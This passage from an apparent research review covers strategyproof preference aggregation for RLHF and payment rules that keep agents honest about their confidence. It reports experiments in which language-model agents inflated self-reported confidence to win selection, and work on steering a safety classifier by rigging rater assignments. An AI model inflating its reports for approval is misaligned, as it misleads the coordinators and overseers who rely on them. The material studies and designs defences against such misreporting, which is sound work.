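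The proof turns elections into RLHF problems. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeller values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and every other answer at almost 0. Applying an RLHF method to these problems gives a voting rule, and if the method is strategyproof, so is the rule.

Now suppose that a strategyproof method always lost less than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the welfare. Its voting rule would have two properties:

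- It could not be a dictatorship. Imagine that the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The dictator's choice, A, has a total value of about 1, but B has a total value of about *k*, so choosing A loses about (*k* − 1)/*k*.
- At least three answers could win. When all the labellers have the same ranking, the method must choose one of their top two answers, because the others are worth almost nothing. If only two answers could ever win, the method would fail whenever everyone ranked two other answers at the top. This step needs at least four answers.

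By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no strategyproof rule has both properties, so the method cannot exist.

The loss remains even if the rule uses chance. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose only between two fixed answers. Suppose each of *k* labellers has a different favourite, but all of them share a second choice that they like almost as much. This compromise has a total value of nearly *k*, compared with about 1 for each favourite. A dictatorship never chooses the compromise. If many answers could have been the compromise, the two-answer rules will rarely include it.

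### Taking a median of the labellers' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof and does well under extra assumptions. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in its first step. It works as follows:

1. For each labeller, find the feature weights that make that labeller's *n* comparisons most probable.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, which is a region very likely to contain the weights behind the labeller's choices. Its radius is proportional to √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*), where *δ* is the accepted chance of error.
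3. Pick one set of weights from each labeller's region and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection produces a range of possible medians.
4. Work out each policy's lowest reward under any of those medians, and choose the policy whose lowest reward is highest.

In the emoji example, with enough data to estimate the weights accurately, the median weights are 0.25 for accuracy and 0 for the other two features whether or not the fifth labeller lies, so the plain answer scores highest.

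The guarantee assumes that the model can raise or lower the average amount of each feature without affecting the others (the hyperrectangle assumption). The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. A labeller who wants more of a feature cannot turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because their weight is already above the median and raising it further leaves the median unchanged.

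The protection can fail when features conflict, as real features often do. Suppose the model must choose between a brief answer and a thorough one, and three labellers weight brevity and thoroughness at (2, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 3). The medians are 2 for brevity and 3 for thoroughness, so the thorough answer wins. The first labeller prefers the brief answer and can make it win by claiming a weight of 4 on brevity, which raises that median to 4.

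Even when the assumption holds, errors in the estimates can give a median weight the wrong sign, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, a labeller's gain from misreporting is at most

constant × *κᵢ* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*)

*κᵢ* is larger when the labeller's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the model might adopt. If *κᵢ* stays the same, collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeller halves the bound.

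A second bound covers the welfare lost, relative to the best policy, when labellers are honest:

constant × √(*d* log(*k*/*δ*)/*k*) + constant × *k* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*))/*n*) × *κ*\*

where *κ*\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeller whose data cover it worst. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimating the weights. Doubling the number of labellers means collecting about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term steady.

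The first term shrinks as more labellers join only if the median of their weights approaches the mean. That is a reasonable assumption when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. If 80% of labellers mildly dislike this information and 20% badly need it, the median stays negative however many labellers take part.

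### What honesty costs with real preferences

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied how much welfare random dictatorship loses in practice. This strategyproof method picks a labeller at random and decides as that person would. Labellers have no reason to lie, because their report matters only if they are picked. In theory, the method can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite, as in the Pell Grant example.

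The researchers fitted preferences to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. On all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. People in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed on what was better but differed in how much they cared. Because the researchers used existing data, they could calculate how much welfare would be lost by ensuring honesty, but not how people would behave if they could steer the result.

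Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if labellers always pick the answer they prefer, with no random variation, and the trained model later chooses between the same kinds of pairs that they judged. In the Borda example, the first labeller could gain by falsely picking C over B because the model gives only its top answer, so the labeller never gets C. If the trained model sometimes had to choose between B and C, the lie would make it give C more often, which the labeller would dislike. A chatbot trained to find the highest-scoring answer it can write is closer to the Borda example.

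### Paying labellers and weighting them by accuracy

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns votes without payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which charge each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the emoji example, the fifth labeller would gain 0.1 from lying but owe 0.99, so they would no longer benefit from it. The developer would need to express everyone's rewards in money and be able to charge labellers, perhaps by deducting the charge from a fixed fee.

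Labelling companies more commonly check accuracy. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), they often mix in "gold" items, whose correct labels they already know, and use the results to screen workers or award bonuses. This can catch careless work on factual questions but not on matters of taste, which have no correct label. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that paying for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because workers can copy the AI's suggestions instead of checking them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat effort and honesty as parts of the same problem, since a labeller may be lazy, dishonest or both.

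Instead of paying labellers, a developer can give more weight to those who have been accurate. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), labellers report the probability *r* that one answer is better than another. The system later learns which answer users preferred, recorded as *y* = 1 or 0, and updates each labeller's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − *α* × average of (*r* − *y*)²)

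where *α* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is the Brier score, so a labeller who wants as much weight as possible does best by reporting their belief.

Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a weight of 1 to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to one that is off by 0.2 to 0.5, and 0 to anything worse. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

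With the Brier penalty and a suitable *α*, the combined reports do almost as well in the long run as the best single labeller. For *N* labellers over *T* rounds, their total squared error exceeds that labeller's by at most 3√(*T* ln *N*/2). With five labellers, the average excess per round is at most 0.27 over 100 rounds and 0.027 over 10,000.

The method depends on learning *y*. Hao and Duan (2026) limit it to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road was congested, which pavement sensors can later confirm. They also assume that labellers want weight for its own sake. A labeller who wants the model to favour a brand could build up weight by reporting honestly on everything else, then use it on the few prompts that mention the brand.

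### Do real labellers do this?

There is little direct evidence that labellers misreport to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite studies of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who lied about their background, experience or devices in screening questions. Those workers wanted access to better-paid tasks, not to change a model.

Steering a model also takes some knowledge of how the developer combines the comparisons, and one labeller among thousands would usually have little effect. Users who rate answers may have stronger motives than paid workers, especially if they can organise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists users and red-teamers (people who test a model by trying to make it misbehave) among those who may have incentives to steer a model.

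Whoever assigns the rating tasks may be able to steer a model even if every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with recorded judgments of whether chatbot responses were safe. In one test, 104 raters each judged three of 104 responses. The researchers used past judgments to predict which responses each rater would call unsafe, then assigned the tasks to get as many "unsafe" judgments as possible. They kept each rater's workload, the number of raters per response and the gender balance unchanged.

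A model trained on these judgments flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past judgments. The effect was much smaller on a different split of the same data (5% compared with 0%). In a separate test with ratings of road hazards in videos, the researchers could raise or lower the model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past judgments, narrowed the gap between the raised and lowered scores.

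## Does paying for accuracy keep reporters honest when they want a particular decision?

Unlike a labeller's taste, a forecast can be checked against a correct answer. Once a company learns whether a database repair worked, it can pay each agent by the Brier score of its forecast. But an agent with a stake in the decision still gains by lying if its belief is close to the point where the decision changes.

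### A small lie near the threshold

Suppose an agent asks to run a repair without supervision. It reports a probability *r* that the repair will succeed, and the coordinator approves if *r* is at least 0.7. If the coordinator refuses, a human engineer takes over, and the company later tries the agent's repair on a copy of the database so it can still score the forecast. The agent receives *w* × [1 − (*r* − *y*)²], where *y* is 1 if the repair succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *w* sets the size of the payment. Approval is worth *b* to the agent.

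Reporting *d* more than it believes lowers the agent's expected payment by *wd*². If the lie is just big enough to reach the threshold, the agent gains *b*. It therefore profits whenever

*b* > *wd*²

or, put differently, whenever its belief is less than √(*b*/*w*) below the threshold. With *w* = 1 and *b* = 0.04, that distance is 0.2, so every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.7 reports 0.7. An agent that believes 0.65 gives up 0.0025 to gain 0.04.

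The company must pay four times as much for accuracy to halve this range. No finite payment eliminates the range, because the cost of the lie falls to zero as the belief approaches the threshold, while the gain stays at *b*.

Agents still exaggerate under a gradual rule, where the probability of approval rises by *s* for each unit of the report. An agent with belief *q* does best to report *q* + *bs*/(2*w*). A small exaggeration barely lowers its expected payment for accuracy, because the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the chance of approval rises in direct proportion. If the probability of approval equals the report, so that *s* = 1, agents add 0.02 to their beliefs.

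### Deducting the reporter's stake

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's stake in the decision from the payment. In the mayor example, suppose the ceremony moves from the park to a banquet hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.5, and the forecaster gets a $50 kickback if the mayor books the hall. The mayor pays the forecaster $1,000 × [1 − (*r* − *y*)²], where *r* is the reported chance of rain and *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 loses $10 of this payment on average by reporting 0.5, but gains the $50 kickback. If the mayor deducts $50 from the payment whenever the ceremony moves indoors, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster again does best by reporting 0.4.

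Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form:

payment = proper score − value to the expert of the decision taken

The decision maker may use any proper score, but no choice of score makes the deduction unnecessary.

A more obvious idea is to compensate experts for not getting the decision they wanted. The mayor would pay $50 if the ceremony stayed in the park and nothing if it moved. The forecaster would then receive $50 either way. This removes the reason to lie, but it gives no reason to tell the truth until the mayor adds a Brier payment.

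Deductions can make experts unwilling to give a forecast. If the mayor paid only $40 × [1 − (*r* − *y*)²], a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 0.6 would expect about $30 from the score but face a $50 deduction. Even with a larger payment, a forecaster who thinks the mayor would book the hall without any forecast may prefer to stay silent and collect the kickback. To prevent this, the expected score for an honest report must be worth at least as much to the expert as their favourite decision, whatever they believe. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts whose interests match the decision maker's or are small compared with them, or employees whose managers can require a forecast.

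Keeping the threshold secret makes lying riskier, but a forecaster who can guess roughly where it is will still lie when the estimate is close to it. Once the deduction is in place, the mayor can keep the threshold secret without harm. The mayor only needs to announce the score and promise to subtract whatever the resulting decision is worth to the forecaster.

#### When the stake is only partly known

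The mayor may not know the exact kickback. If it lies between $40 and $60 and the mayor deducts $50, a stake of at most $10 remains, in either direction. By the threshold inequality, this stake can move a report by at most √(10/1,000) = 0.1.

Boutilier's general bounds cover experts who have a stake in every possible decision. If the decision maker knows each stake only to within a range of width *δ*, an expert can gain at most 2*δ* by lying. The limit falls to *δ* if the decision maker always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint. With a Brier payment of weight *w*, the largest misreports in these two cases are √(2*δ*/*w*) and √(*δ*/*w*).

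Such misreports do limited harm because they change the decision only when the expert's belief is near the threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent. If the wrong venue costs the mayor $20 for every percentage point between the belief and the threshold, a shift of 10 percentage points costs at most $200. Boutilier suggests designing scores that penalize misreports most heavily near thresholds, since misreports elsewhere don't change the decision.

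Boutilier also briefly suggested that a decision maker could restore complete honesty by choosing at random, with probabilities that shift gradually as the forecast changes. This fails under the Brier score because, as the calculation for gradual rules shows, a reporter with any stake left over after the deduction still gains from a small exaggeration.

### Raising the bar instead

A deduction requires something the decision maker can take away. An AI agent may have no money, and its developer may have fixed its reward for accuracy during training. The decision maker then controls only which reports to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, worked out the best approval rule for this case.

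Suppose a successful unsupervised repair is worth $1,000 to the company, a failed one costs it $1,000, and handing the job to the human engineer is worth $400. Approval is then better when the chance of success exceeds (400 + 1,000)/(1,000 + 1,000) = 0.7. Ideally, the coordinator would approve every agent with a belief above 0.7 and none below.

No approval rule can depend on the report and keep reports honest. Honesty requires that an agent with belief *q* gain nothing by reporting *r*, and vice versa. Under the Brier score, both conditions hold only if the approval probabilities at *q* and *r* differ by at most (*w*/*b*) × (*r* − *q*)². If we divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 equal steps, the approval probability can change by at most (*w*/*b*)/10,000 per step, or (*w*/*b*)/100 in total. With a million steps, the total change can be at most a millionth of *w*/*b*. Only a rule that ignores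 the report satisfies the limit for every number of steps.

Straight-line rules, such as approving with probability equal to the report, distort reports by an amount the coordinator could easily subtract, but they cannot sort the agents correctly. Any chance of approval for a report below 0.7 attracts agents with beliefs near that report, whom the coordinator wants to refuse. The rule must therefore never approve a report below 0.7, and a straight line that is zero there is zero everywhere. The coordinator itself creates the reason to misreport by choosing the rule that serves it best.

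#### The reserve report

The coordinator can still make the right decisions from false reports if it knows how agents will lie. Lovén and Tarkoma define the reserve report as the one that would cost a borderline agent, whose belief is exactly 0.7, as much as approval is worth. Under the Brier score,

reserve report = borderline belief + √(*b*/*w*)

With a stake of 0.04 and *w* = 1, the reserve is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The coordinator approves reports of 0.9 or more and refuses the rest.

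| Agent's belief | Cost of reporting 0.9 | Value of approval | Report sent | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.04 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.68 | 0.0484 | 0.04 | 0.68 | No |
| 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.04 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.04 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | No need to lie | 0.04 | 0.95 | Yes |

Every agent with a belief between 0.7 and 0.9 inflates its report to 0.9, while agents below 0.7 don't because lying would cost them too much. The coordinator therefore approves exactly the agents it would approve if it could see their beliefs. If the bar were 0.7, agents with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 would also be approved. If beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, those wrong approvals would cost an average of $40 per request.

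The reserve comes from the choice facing a single borderline agent, so it does not depend on how many good and bad agents there are. It does vary with the score used to pay forecasters. With a borderline belief of 0.6 and a stake of 0.04, the reserve is 0.80 under the Brier score and about 0.73 under the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

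#### The critical slope

With an abrupt bar at 0.9, a report of 0.901 is approved and one of 0.899 is rejected. The coordinator can avoid this by raising the probability of approval gradually, provided the rise is steep enough. Approval must be certain from 0.9 upwards. Below that, the probability of approval at a report *r* must not exceed (*r* − 0.7)²/0.04, which is the report's cost to a borderline agent divided by the value of approval. A more generous rule would make lying worthwhile for some agents with beliefs below 0.7.

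Lovén and Tarkoma define the critical slope using straight lines that start on this ceiling, at some report between 0.7 and 0.9, and end at certain approval at 0.9. The critical slope is the limit that the steepest of these lines approach. A line that starts at *r* has a slope of

[1 − (*r* − 0.7)²/0.04] / (0.9 − *r*) = (*r* − 0.5)/0.04

This is 5 when *r* is 0.7 and approaches 10 as *r* approaches 0.9, so the critical slope is 10. Under the Brier score, the critical slope always equals 2 divided by the gap between the borderline belief and the reserve, which here is 2/0.2. A rule that refuses every report up to 0.8, then raises the chance of approval in a straight line until approval is certain at 0.9, has this slope and sorts the agents as well as the abrupt bar does.

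Under a gentler rule, the chance of approval might rise from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.9, with a slope of 5. An agent with a belief of 0.68 would then report 0.78 and have a 40% chance of approval, although the coordinator should refuse it. An agent with a belief of 0.75 would report 0.85 and have only a 75% chance.

A slope slightly below the critical one does little harm if the coordinator chooses the rule well, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall. If beliefs are spread evenly, a coordinator who limits the slope to 9 instead of 10 can keep the loss to at most about 3 cents per request.

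#### When no bar is high enough

If approval is worth too much to the agents, no reserve exists. A borderline agent, whose belief is 0.7, can exaggerate at most by reporting 1, which costs it (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If approval is worth 0.16, every agent with a belief above 0.6 is willing to report 1 to get it.

Lovén and Tarkoma's fallback is to approve reports of 1 with probability 0.09/0.16, or about 56%, and to refuse all other reports. A report of 1 is then worth only 0.09 to the agent, so agents with beliefs below 0.7 stop lying. But the coordinator also turns away 44% of the agents that deserve approval.

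The fallback is the best rule among those that keep out almost every agent with a belief below 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma left open how it compares with rules that let some of these agents in, and it can do worse than such a rule. With beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fallback earns about $51 more per request than sending every job to the engineer. Over the same baseline, approving every report of 1 earns $80, even though it lets in agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7, and perfect sorting would earn $90.

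A developer who can change the agent's rewards can also give accuracy more weight, until the relative value of approval is low enough for a reserve to exist. Another option is to use the logarithmic score, under which a reserve always exists because an agent that reports 1 and is wrong faces an unlimited penalty.

#### What the raised bar requires

The coordinator must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If the true stake were 0.0625 instead of 0.04, a bar at 0.9 would let in agents with beliefs above 0.65. If it were 0.01, the same bar would let in only those with beliefs above 0.8.

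The company must also observe the outcome of refused repairs. If it scored only the repairs it approved, agents whose repairs it refused would receive no accuracy payment, and these calculations would no longer hold.

The coordinator must also keep to its rule. If an agent honestly reports 0.75, the coordinator will be tempted to approve, since 0.75 is above 0.7. Once agents expect that, those with beliefs a little below 0.7 will start reporting 0.75 too.

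Lovén and Tarkoma also assume a single encounter with an agent that calculates its best report exactly. Experiments on language models test how closely the models fit that description. A coordinator that deals with the same agent repeatedly could threaten to withdraw the agent's permissions if its reports prove inflated. The number of observations needed to detect an inflation of size *d* from outcomes is proportional to 1/*d*², so detecting an inflation of 0.02 takes about 100 times as many observations as detecting one of 0.2.

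The reports remain false even when the approvals are right. Agents with beliefs of 0.72 and 0.88 both report 0.9, so their beliefs cannot be recovered from their reports. This is harmless if the coordinator uses the reports only to approve or refuse, but it matters if someone else reads them as probabilities, or if the coordinator averages them, because averaging does not remove inflation that all the agents share.

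To get honest reports as well, the coordinator would have to charge each approved agent exactly what approval is worth to it, as in Boutilier's deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that, where a reserve exists, this charge makes the reports honest but does not improve the approvals, so it is useful only if someone needs the reported numbers themselves.

### Several recommenders with opposed interests

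Experts with a stake in a decision often want different outcomes. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that must decide how much to spend on flood barriers. It asks several experts, called recommenders, how likely an extreme storm is within five years. One has ties to a construction company and gains from every dollar the city spends. Another owns property that the barriers would make less valuable. The city does not know these stakes, so it cannot deduct them, and it has a fixed budget for accuracy payments.

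The city's target is the amount it would spend if it knew what everyone believed. Unless the target ignores beliefs altogether, no finite budget can guarantee that the city hits it exactly. The city may try to correct for lies by using a spending rule that differs from the target, but if the same reports came from honest recommenders, the correction would itself cause an error.

How close the city can get depends on how sharply the target responds to beliefs:

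| Target | What the city can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Spending ignores beliefs | No error |
| Spending jumps by an amount *J* at some threshold | A worst-case error of at least *J*/16, whatever the budget |
| Spending rises steadily with the average belief | An error that shrinks as the budget or the number of recommenders grows, but never reaches zero |
| Spending rises steadily, and the only stakes are bribes from a rational outsider | No error, if the budget is large enough and spending never falls to zero |

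For an all-or-nothing barrier costing $100 million, the worst-case error is at least $6.25 million in expected spending, even if the agents' stakes are tiny. The coordinator with its bar at 0.9 avoids this problem because it knows the size and direction of each agent's stake.

#### Spending that follows the average

Now suppose the city wants to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the average belief. For a target like this, Wüthrich and colleagues divide the budget equally among the recommenders and pay each one by a quadratic score similar to the Brier score. Let *n* be the number of recommenders, *M* the budget, *L* the slope of the target ($100 million), and *c* what one recommender gains per dollar of spending. That recommender then exaggerates by 3*cL*/*M*, if the scale has room, and changes spending by

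(*L*/*n*) × 3*cL*/*M* = 3*cL*²/(*nM*)

With 20 recommenders and a budget of $5 million, a recommender who gains one cent per dollar exaggerates their report by 0.6, which raises spending by $3 million. With 100 recommenders and the same budget, that person still exaggerates by 0.6, but spending rises by only $600,000.

A property owner who loses one cent per dollar spent has the opposite incentive, but the two lies may not cancel. Suppose there are 20 recommenders, and the property owner and the recommender who gains from spending both believe the chance of a storm is 0.3. The one who gains reports 0.9. The property owner would like to subtract 0.6 but can't report less than 0, so spending still ends up $1.5 million too high.

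The general bound is proportional to the sum of the stakes' sizes, regardless of their direction, so opposing stakes don't cancel out. Adding recommenders therefore helps only if the new ones have smaller stakes than the existing ones. If each new recommender has a stake of the same size, the total grows as fast as *n* and the bound doesn't change.

The city can also limit how far any one report counts above or below a central value. Halving this limit halves the bound on manipulation, but it also discards some of what an honest recommender with unusual information knows. If the target is steep in some places and flat in others, Wüthrich and colleagues concentrate the accuracy payments on the steep parts, where a lie changes spending most. They proved that for a family of such targets, no other design can improve on this one by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. The constant is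 several thousand, so the bounds are more useful for predicting how manipulation grows or shrinks than for estimating its size.

Splitting a fixed budget also avoids a cost that Boutilier found when extending deductions to a market where experts take turns revising a shared forecast. In that market, the decision maker had to pay the experts a subsidy that grew in proportion to their number.

#### Bribes from outside

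The city can do better when the recommenders have no stake in the decision and their only reason to misreport is a bribe from a construction company. In the model, the company promises each bribed recommender a share of whatever the city spends. The recommender's share includes part of the $30 million that the city would have spent anyway, so even a small bribe is expensive compared with the extra spending it produces. If the accuracy payments are large enough, the company's best choice is to offer no bribes, and every recommender reports honestly.

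Wüthrich and colleagues calculated that if a company makes a 5% profit on the city's spending, a budget of $100 million divided by the number of recommenders is enough. That is $100 million for one recommender, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100. The company could gain at most $5 million by moving spending from its minimum to its maximum, which equals the city's budget with 20 recommenders. The guarantee does not cover a company that pays a flat fee for a particular report, because that bribe would not grow with total spending.

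Paying reporters enough to keep them honest can cost more than the decision is worth. Wüthrich and colleagues simulated a lender that asks recommenders whether borrowers will repay. They based it on their own study in Uganda, where 85% of 75 smallholder farmers fully repaid loans of about $80. In the simulation, a briber stood to gain the full value of each loan, and the lender had to pay recommenders enough to make bribery pointless. Ten honest recommenders could give a reasonably accurate estimate, but the lender needed about 100,000 to use their reports and still make a profit, which was then 4.5% of the loan value. With fewer, it could profit only by lending almost regardless of what they said.

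## Do language models inflate their reports when the reports decide something?

The approval rules above assume that an agent works out which report benefits it most and then sends it. Language models may not do this, and training may have made them habitually honest or boastful, largely regardless of their incentives. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested how models change their stated confidence when it determines who gets selected.

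### Six agents and two places

The main test used 200 web-search queries. Six agents each proposed documents for every query, and the coordinator kept the documents of the two agents that reported the highest confidence. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model.

The researchers first recorded each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, and treated that confidence as the agent's belief. They then asked the same model for its confidence again under three sets of instructions. The neutral version repeated the question. In the second, they told the agent that it would gain from selection, and in the third they added a Brier payment.

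| Instructions | Average rise over the neutral version | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0% |
| Selection pays | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection pays, plus a Brier payment | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column counts only agents whose initial confidence was too low for a place.

The Brier payment deterred exaggeration better than theory predicts. A place was worth 1 to an agent and the Brier payment had a weight of 1, so by the threshold inequality an agent could gain by exaggerating whenever it needed less than a full point of exaggeration to win a place. This was true of practically every agent, yet about half of them passed up the gain. The models may have taken the mention of accuracy as a request for honesty.

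Wording alone can change these numbers considerably. Even under the neutral instructions, the second answer differed from the first by 0.185 on average. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts can change a model's confidence enough to alter a decision made at a threshold. In *Nudgeability* (2026), phrases expressing confidence or doubt changed how often models answered a question themselves instead of delegating it, in some cases by more than 60 percentage points. Which questions they switched on was only weakly related to which ones they could answer unaided. The neutral version in Zhou and colleagues' test accounts for the effect of asking twice, but some of the remaining rise could be a reaction to the mention of winning a place rather than a calculated lie.

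Inflated claims can make selection worse than chance. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents that reported their own quality. When some could inflate their scores, the highest claims came from the worst agents, so sending work to the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. In a test with Claude models, choosing by claims also did worse than choosing at random (8.90 against 9.30). Choosing by verified quality scores came close to the best possible result.

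### A payment in four parts

Zhou and colleagues designed a payment, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, that makes honest reports an agent's best choice even when it wants a place. It has four parts:

- **A deduction.** The coordinator subtracts what a place is worth from the payment of each selected agent, as Boutilier proposed.
- **Random audits.** The coordinator checks each agent's documents with a fixed probability, 30% by default, whether or not it selected that agent. It divides any payment that depends on the result by this probability, so the expected payment is the same as if it checked everything.
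- **A charge for displacing others.** A selected agent earns credit if an audit finds its documents relevant, but pays for the value that the other agents would have added without it, judged by their reports.
- **A Brier payment.** The first three parts reward an agent for getting the right selection, but many different reports can lead to the same selection. In one example, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 at no cost. The Brier payment makes 0.165 the single best report.

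Suppose there is one place, an agent believes its documents have a 0.60 chance of being relevant, and its best rival reports 0.65. The agent can take the place by reporting 0.66, but the deduction cancels the benefit of the place. The agent then expects a credit of 0.60, pays a charge of 0.65, and loses 0.06² = 0.0036 of its Brier payment, so lying lowers its expected payoff by 0.0536. With only the deduction and the Brier payment, lying would lower it by 0.0036. Honesty is the best choice either way, but the charge makes the loss from lying larger, so an agent that miscalculates is less likely to conclude that lying is worthwhile.

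The proof follows the logic of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. An agent's expected payoff equals the total value of the selection, apart from the Brier payment and a term the agent cannot influence. This total values the agent's own documents at its true belief and the other agents' documents at their reports. The coordinator picks the selection with the highest reported total, so if the agent reports honestly, the coordinator picks the selection that is best for the agent, whatever the others report.

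The coordinator must know exactly what a place is worth, and agents must care only about their average payment in the current round. Rare audits also make payments erratic. At a 10% audit rate, payments on the web queries varied about 15 times as much, measured by variance, as under full auditing, and the coordinator audited nobody in more than half the rounds.

### What the models did with a calculator

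Zhou and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool did not mark the best one, and each model still chose its own report.

| Result | Brier payment only | Deduction and Brier payment | All four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
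| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Agents that chose a report with the highest payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

The deduction accounted for most of the benefit. Combining it with only a Brier payment kept reports closer to beliefs than the full mechanism did, and produced the honest selection more often, by 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). This may be because its payoffs are easier to work out, since they depend only on an agent's own report and not on which other agent it displaces. The full mechanism produced slightly more accurate reports overall, with an average squared error of 0.403 compared with 0.412.

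The case for the extra parts rests mainly on simulations in which a program, not a language model, chose the reports. The extra parts helped in these simulations, but not enough to reassure an operator who can only guess what its agents want. When the researchers added random errors to the program's payoff estimates, the full mechanism cut the share of reports that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%. When the coordinator misjudged the value of a place by 5%, the full mechanism produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, against about 15% for the deduction and Brier payment.

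This program also produced the results for the 50 database incidents. Language models investigated the faults and supplied the beliefs, and the program picked the most profitable reports. Under the Brier payment alone, the two selected agents met the benchmark's test for a successful diagnosis in 62.7% of cases, compared with 90.7% under the full mechanism. These figures assume perfectly calculating agents, so they may overstate the harm today's models would do to the coordinator if they chose their own reports.

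More accurate beliefs don't prevent this distortion. In the simulation on web queries, DeepSeek's beliefs had by far the lowest error, but the program exaggerated them most under the Brier payment, by 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. How far an agent must exaggerate depends partly on how far its honest figure is from the cutoff.

#### Did the calculator help agents exploit the rule?

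Under the Brier payment alone, 51.6% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff without the calculator and 75.3% with it. Crossing was almost always profitable, so an agent that could see its payoffs had more reason to lie. But the agents with the calculator also saw their rivals' reports, so they knew how high their own reports had to be. That information could have raised the crossing rate by itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the calculator's effect.

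When the researchers tested the deduction and the full mechanism on language models, the models always had the calculator. A model without it might not notice that honesty is now its best strategy, or might be honest for other reasons.

### Frontier models and hidden effort

More capable models can work out simple payoffs without a calculator, but they differ in whether they act on the results. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied agents deciding whether to do costly work for someone else. In this problem, which economists call moral hazard, an agent bears the full cost of effort that others cannot see but receives only part of the benefit.

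In Malenfant's game, two agents must each choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up the chance to earn a reward on its own task, and it can then post a warning. A confident report from an agent that skipped its checks would pose a similar problem for a coordinator.

One experiment scripted the partner's behaviour so that a query always led to team success and skipping it always led to failure. The agent's own task was worth 0.35, a query cost *k*, and team success was worth *α*, the agent's share of the team reward. A query therefore paid only if

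*α* > 0.35 + *k*

With a query cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needed a share above 0.45. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. The table shows how often three of the models bought the query when buying it would lose them 0.05, leave them even or gain them 0.05.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
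| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

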